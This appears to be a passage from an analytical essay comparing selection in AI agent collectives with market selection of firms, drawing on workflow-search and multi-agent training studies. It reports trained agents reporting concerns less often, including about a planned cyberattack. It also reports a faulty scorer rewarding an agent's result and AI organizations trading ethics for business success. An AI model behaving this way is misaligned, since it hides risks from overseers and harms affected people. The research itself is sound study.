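where η is a small step size and the derivative measures how much the score would rise if that component changed slightly. Every component therefore moves in the direction that raises the joint score.

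Suppose two components each produce a number, x and y, and the team's score is 10 − (x + y − 4)². Both numbers start at zero, so the score starts at −6. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves each number to 0.8 and the score to 4.24. After ten updates the sum is 3.98 and the score is almost 10, although neither component has any information about the target of 4.

Then training stops and the target changes to 7. The team still produces about 4 and scores about 1. If training resumed, ten more updates would bring the sum close to 7. The team and the training process together adjust to raise the score, but the team alone does not. If one component could see the target, and the target had varied during training, the updates could have taught that component to make the sum match whatever target it saw, including 7.

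Developers of language models estimate the direction of improvement from trial runs. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a chief executive and up to eight specialists, who shared files and a message board. For most tasks they ran 16 attempts and compared each attempt's score with the average. If four attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes everything the model wrote, in every role, more likely if it came from a successful attempt and less likely if it came from a failure. Comparing attempts this way does not reward the spite in Schaffer's model, because the attempts run separately and none can lower another's score.

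### The conditions compared

| Condition | Joint training on a team score | Automated search over workflows | Market competition between AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Comes from repeated attempts at the same task | Limited to the designs the search tries | May be low if many firms use the same models |
| Retention | Nearly perfect, in the model's weights | Exact, because a workflow is a file | Exact for software, weaker for customers and contracts |
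| Link from score to copying | Direct, if the score is right | Direct, but the winner may be lucky | Indirect, because profit must lead to growth or imitation |
| Strength | High, with many updates in a short time | High, if only the best candidate survives | Slow through closures, possibly fast through imitation |
| Level at which success is scored | The team | The whole workflow | The firm, and also the systems inside it |
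| Stable circumstances | Developers choose the training tasks, but use may differ | Often a single kind of task | Rivals and prices keep changing |

Training, like Alchian's market selection, needs variety because it can only reward methods that are tried. If all 16 attempts in a group earn the same score, none is better than average, and Zarov and colleagues discard the group. A method that the team uses in one attempt out of 1,000 appears in about 1.6 percent of groups, which may be enough for training to reinforce it eventually.

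Similarly, a workflow search can return only the best of the candidates it has tried, although *AdaptFlow* (2025) defines the aim as finding the candidate with the highest expected score in the whole search space. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) reports that optimized workflows converge on a small family of structures for each kind of task. These structures may be the best ones, or the searches may have explored too few others.

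AI collectives differ most from firms in retention. Winter's bakeries could pick new prices every January, but a trained model keeps its weights until someone changes them. A better method also doesn't need an owner willing to reinvest in order to spread, because the developer bases each update on the score. Selection is also fast. The share of Avalon teams in which one member reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent over 200 updates, whereas the firm data implied that selection would take decades or centuries.

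The survivor claim is therefore stronger for a trained collective than for firms. The trained collective will usually score higher on the training tasks than the one the developer started with. It may not be the best possible team, because training improves it in small steps and can stop at a local peak, as Levinthal's firms did. The new-conditions claim remains open because the updates reflect only the training tasks.

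### Whose success counts

A high team score doesn't show which members contributed to it. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play cooperative games. Each agent had its own adjustable weights, but the reward was for the team. In one kitchen game, the reward rose while one cook learned to do all the work and the other stood idle. In a different kitchen, where the cooks had to hand things to each other, they cooperated. In a harvesting game, the reward hardly changed, although the agents had learned to leave more of the crop to regrow.

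The idle cook doesn't weaken the survivor claim, since the team still scores well. But if the working cook fails or the kitchen changes, the idle cook has learned nothing useful. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls such "lazy agents" a persistent problem.

Developers can reward each agent for its own contribution instead, as *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes. If the team scores 1 with the idle cook and 1 without him, he contributed nothing. Contributions are harder to measure when they depend on who else is present. One solution, the Shapley value, averages an agent's contribution over every smaller team it could join. A team of eight has 256 subsets, and a team of 20 has more than a million. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) judges the method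 intractable for large teams. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines a team reward with separate rewards for each role. This gives every member a reason to work, but a member may then earn a high reward for its role at the team's expense.

In a market, selection acts on companies and on the systems inside them at the same time. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, describes this with the Price equation, which splits the change in average performance π into two parts:

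w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)].

Here w is fitness, meaning how much a group or member grows or multiplies. The first term is positive if better-performing groups grow faster, and the second is positive if better-performing members spread within their groups.

Suppose two companies each run ten AI systems. Careful systems contribute more to profit, but managers prefer to copy the ones that write impressive reports.

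| | Careful systems before | Showy systems before | Careful systems after | Showy systems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Company B | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 9 | 12 |

Company A is better run, so under market competition it grows by 20 percent while company B shrinks by 10 percent. Yet the average system gets worse, because showy systems spread within both companies and the share of careful systems falls from 50 to 43 percent.

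Harré points out that companies can copy a successful AI system instantly, while promoting a person fills one of a limited number of posts. Selection inside companies may therefore act much faster than selection between them. This helps a company if its managers judge systems well, but it can spread faults if they can't see what matters, as it did among Ely and Szentes's machines. Harré offers a way to separate the two effects but doesn't measure them for AI-run firms.

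### A winner chosen by luck

If scores depend mostly on luck, selection won't reliably favor better workflows, even when score alone determines which ones are copied. Suppose a developer tests 50 workflows on 100 questions, and each workflow gets 60 percent of such questions right on average. The standard error of a workflow's score is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent scores will on average be about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 71 percent by chance but average 60 percent on new questions.

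Usually some workflows really are better than others. In the next table, their true accuracies are assumed to have a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

| Questions used to test each workflow | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71.9% | 61.7% |
| 1,000 | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Unlimited | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With 100 questions, the search picks a better-than-average workflow, but six sevenths of the winner's apparent lead is luck. The problem is smaller if the workflows use the same underlying model and tend to fail on the same questions, because their scores then vary less.

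Developers can guard against luck by setting some questions aside. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tests the selected agents on questions that its searches never used. But new questions don't help if the scoring is faulty. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an AI research agent whose solution got a prediction error of exactly zero because its scoring code confused text labels with numbers. The search treated this unremarkable solution as the best candidate. A second test with the same code could have repeated the mistake, so the scoring has to be outside the agent's control.

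### Workflows on tasks they were not selected for

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) tests how well searched workflows transfer to other kinds of question. One search method, AFlow, builds a workflow step by step. The other, AgentDropout, starts with a fully connected team and removes links that seem unnecessary. Each search used at most 100 questions of one kind, such as law or mathematics. The researchers then tested the resulting workflow, unchanged, on that kind of question and five others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the AgentDropout teams, averaged over three runs.

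| Team selected on | Law | Detective puzzles | Combining documents | Science | Mathematics | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Common sense | 0.6 | 0.5 | 41.5 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 72.5 |
| The same kind of question as the test | 63.5 | 47.9 | 58.4 | 38.9 | 63.8 | 72.5 |

The common-sense questions all had true-or-false answers. The team selected on those questions did well on them, but on other tests it gave answers such as "True" to multiple-choice questions. Like the firm with the fixed markup, the team had a good record only because one condition, in this case the answer format, had never changed.

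The law team transferred much better. Its score fell from 63.5 percent on law to an average of 55.8 percent on the other five tests. This fall, which So and colleagues cite as evidence of over-specialization, came almost entirely from harder questions, since the teams selected for those five tests averaged only 56.3 percent on them. Across all six tests, AgentDropout teams averaged 57.5 percent on the kind of question they were selected for, compared with 46.2 percent for teams selected for a different kind. The gap was smaller for AFlow, at 52.9 percent compared with 49.1 percent.

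The results also count against a strong survivor claim. Across six kinds of question and two search methods, the workflow selected on a kind of question beat the five selected on other kinds in only three of 12 cases. The AFlow workflow selected on science scored lowest of the six on science. Some of these differences are small enough to be noise, but this pattern is what one would expect if searches on so few questions often pick workflows that scored well by luck.

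Varied conditions during selection do not guarantee a workflow that handles all of them. When AgentDropout selected on a mixture of all six kinds of question, with the total number of questions unchanged, it averaged 56.8 percent, almost as much as the specialized teams. But with a different underlying model, it averaged only 22 percent, compared with 49 percent for the specialized teams.

A workflow can also transfer well for reasons unrelated to teamwork. The law team scored higher on science than the science team did, yet its score for keeping to distinct roles, by So and colleagues' measure, was only 22 percent of what it had been on law. The underlying model could apparently answer the questions by itself. Correct answers on new tasks are therefore weak evidence that the members have adapted as a team.

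Developers of rival search methods, who have their own methods to promote, also report poor transfer. *A²Flow* (2025) states that AFlow does badly on unfamiliar tasks, and *HierFlow* (2026) states that workflows found by searching on one task often fail in other domains. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* proposes having a language model use lessons from earlier searches to design a new workflow for each task. This worked on four unfamiliar benchmarks, but the flexibility comes from the model that redesigns the workflow.

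### A team trained on a shared reward

Zarov and colleagues trained their model on 147 kinds of task, including software projects, financial trading and games. Over the 200 updates, its average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent, and it improved on 12 of them. Joint training on varied tasks can therefore improve performance on new ones, which supports a limited form of the new-conditions claim.

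Working as a team of up to eight specialists, the trained model beat a single copy of itself on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. Much of this gain came from doing more work. A single agent made to write as much as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain on the benchmarks where the team had been ahead. Eight agents working independently, with another copy choosing among their answers, averaged within a percentage point of the team. The team's clearest advantage was speed, as it took only about a third as long as the single agent.

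The developers also chose what the score rewarded. To discourage ruinous risks in tasks about building wealth, they used a reward between expected wealth and the growth rate that the Kelly rule maximizes. Even so, the eight-specialist team lost 23 percent of its money on a betting benchmark, compared with 4 percent for the single agent.

Zarov and colleagues then tested copies of the model in situations they had not trained it on. In one, each agent could keep its money or contribute to a common fund. The average contribution was 49 percent early in training, 81 percent at the halfway point, 31 percent at the three-quarter point and 51 percent at the end. When agents could punish one another for giving too little, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. If training on a shared reward had given the agents a general aim of raising the group's total, they should have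 contributed nearly everything even without punishment. But they may have understood the game as one in which each player was supposed to earn the most.

In another game, each agent chose between a safe reward and a hunt that gave a larger reward if at least six of the eight agents took part. The share choosing the hunt fell from 98 to 56 percent during training. This is weaker evidence, because even an agent acting only for the group's benefit should choose the safe reward if the hunt is likely to fail.

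Training also changed behaviour that the score did not cover. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none of the 2,400 agents did so at any stage, but they reported concerns less often as training went on. Early in training, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector. From the halfway point on, this happened in at most 7 percent of runs. In a second scenario, about a planned cyberattack, reporting fell from 77 percent of runs to none. In a third, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this explanation.

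### An organization and a single agent with the same goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of language models with single copies of the same model. In ten of the 12 tasks, the models wrote a business proposal, for example to raise a bank's profits. In the other two, they wrote software, either to recommend news articles when false stories drew more readers, or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. Shen and colleagues scored business success and ethics from 0 to 1. The ethics score for a proposal measured how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For the software, the ethics score depended on how many false stories it recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

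| Task | Organization's lead in business score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Difference in ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Difference in ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations pursued the business goal more effectively than single agents did and paid less attention to everything else. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22 percent of the ethics gap in the proposals. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and agents with narrow tasks tended to ignore ethical problems. Agents who raised concerns often got no reply, and the others stopped emailing them. This resembles selection inside the organization, since the contributions that reached the final proposal came from agents who went along.

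With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings, and OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, so the effect depends on the model and the task. The experiment also differs from the case Alchian's argument would cover, because nobody had trained or selected these organizations on their joint results, and the agents knew what the client wanted. A group can evidently pursue a goal more single-mindedly than one of its members would alone, but this doesn't show that it can acquire a goal none of them pursues.

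### How to tell steering from a good fit

In 2022 researchers studied how past success can fail to predict behaviour in new conditions, under the name "goal misgeneralization". Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent beside a partner that visited coloured spheres in the rewarded order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and lost points.

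These were single agents, but the coin example matters for collectives too. The agent could get past obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves. It was heading for the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training. A collective might likewise steer toward a stand-in for its score. To find out, researchers would have to stop training and then see how the collective responds to different kinds of change.

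| Change made after training stops | Collective that only fits past conditions | Collective that steers toward a stand-in | Collective that steers toward its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual method stops working | Keeps using the method | Finds another way to reach the stand-in | Finds another way to raise the score |
| The stand-in no longer goes with the score | Acts as before | Follows the stand-in | Follows the score |
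| One member stops working | Leaves that member's work undone | Reorganizes to reach the stand-in | Reorganizes to raise the score |

The collective must be able to notice the change, or it might fail only because it lacked information. The new method must also be one it did not practise in training. Otherwise, a team that just switches between two stored habits by a rule would look like one that steers toward a goal.

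Language models make the test harder to interpret because they can read instructions. A team told about a new goal may pursue it well because each member already could. Researchers would therefore need to give the same task to the model as it was before joint training, and to a single agent allowed the same amount of computation. Only an advantage over both would suggest that joint training had added something to the group. Researchers would also need enough new tasks to rule out luck. If one system's true accuracy is 60 percent and another's is 65 percent, each has to answer about 750 questions before the difference equals two standard errors.

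One test in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* changes the agents' goal after the search. During the search, the agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and afterwards they have to write them for jumping. Passing many such tests would be much stronger evidence that a collective is a single optimizer than scoring well in training alone. But the evidence would still cover only the kinds of change that researchers had tried.
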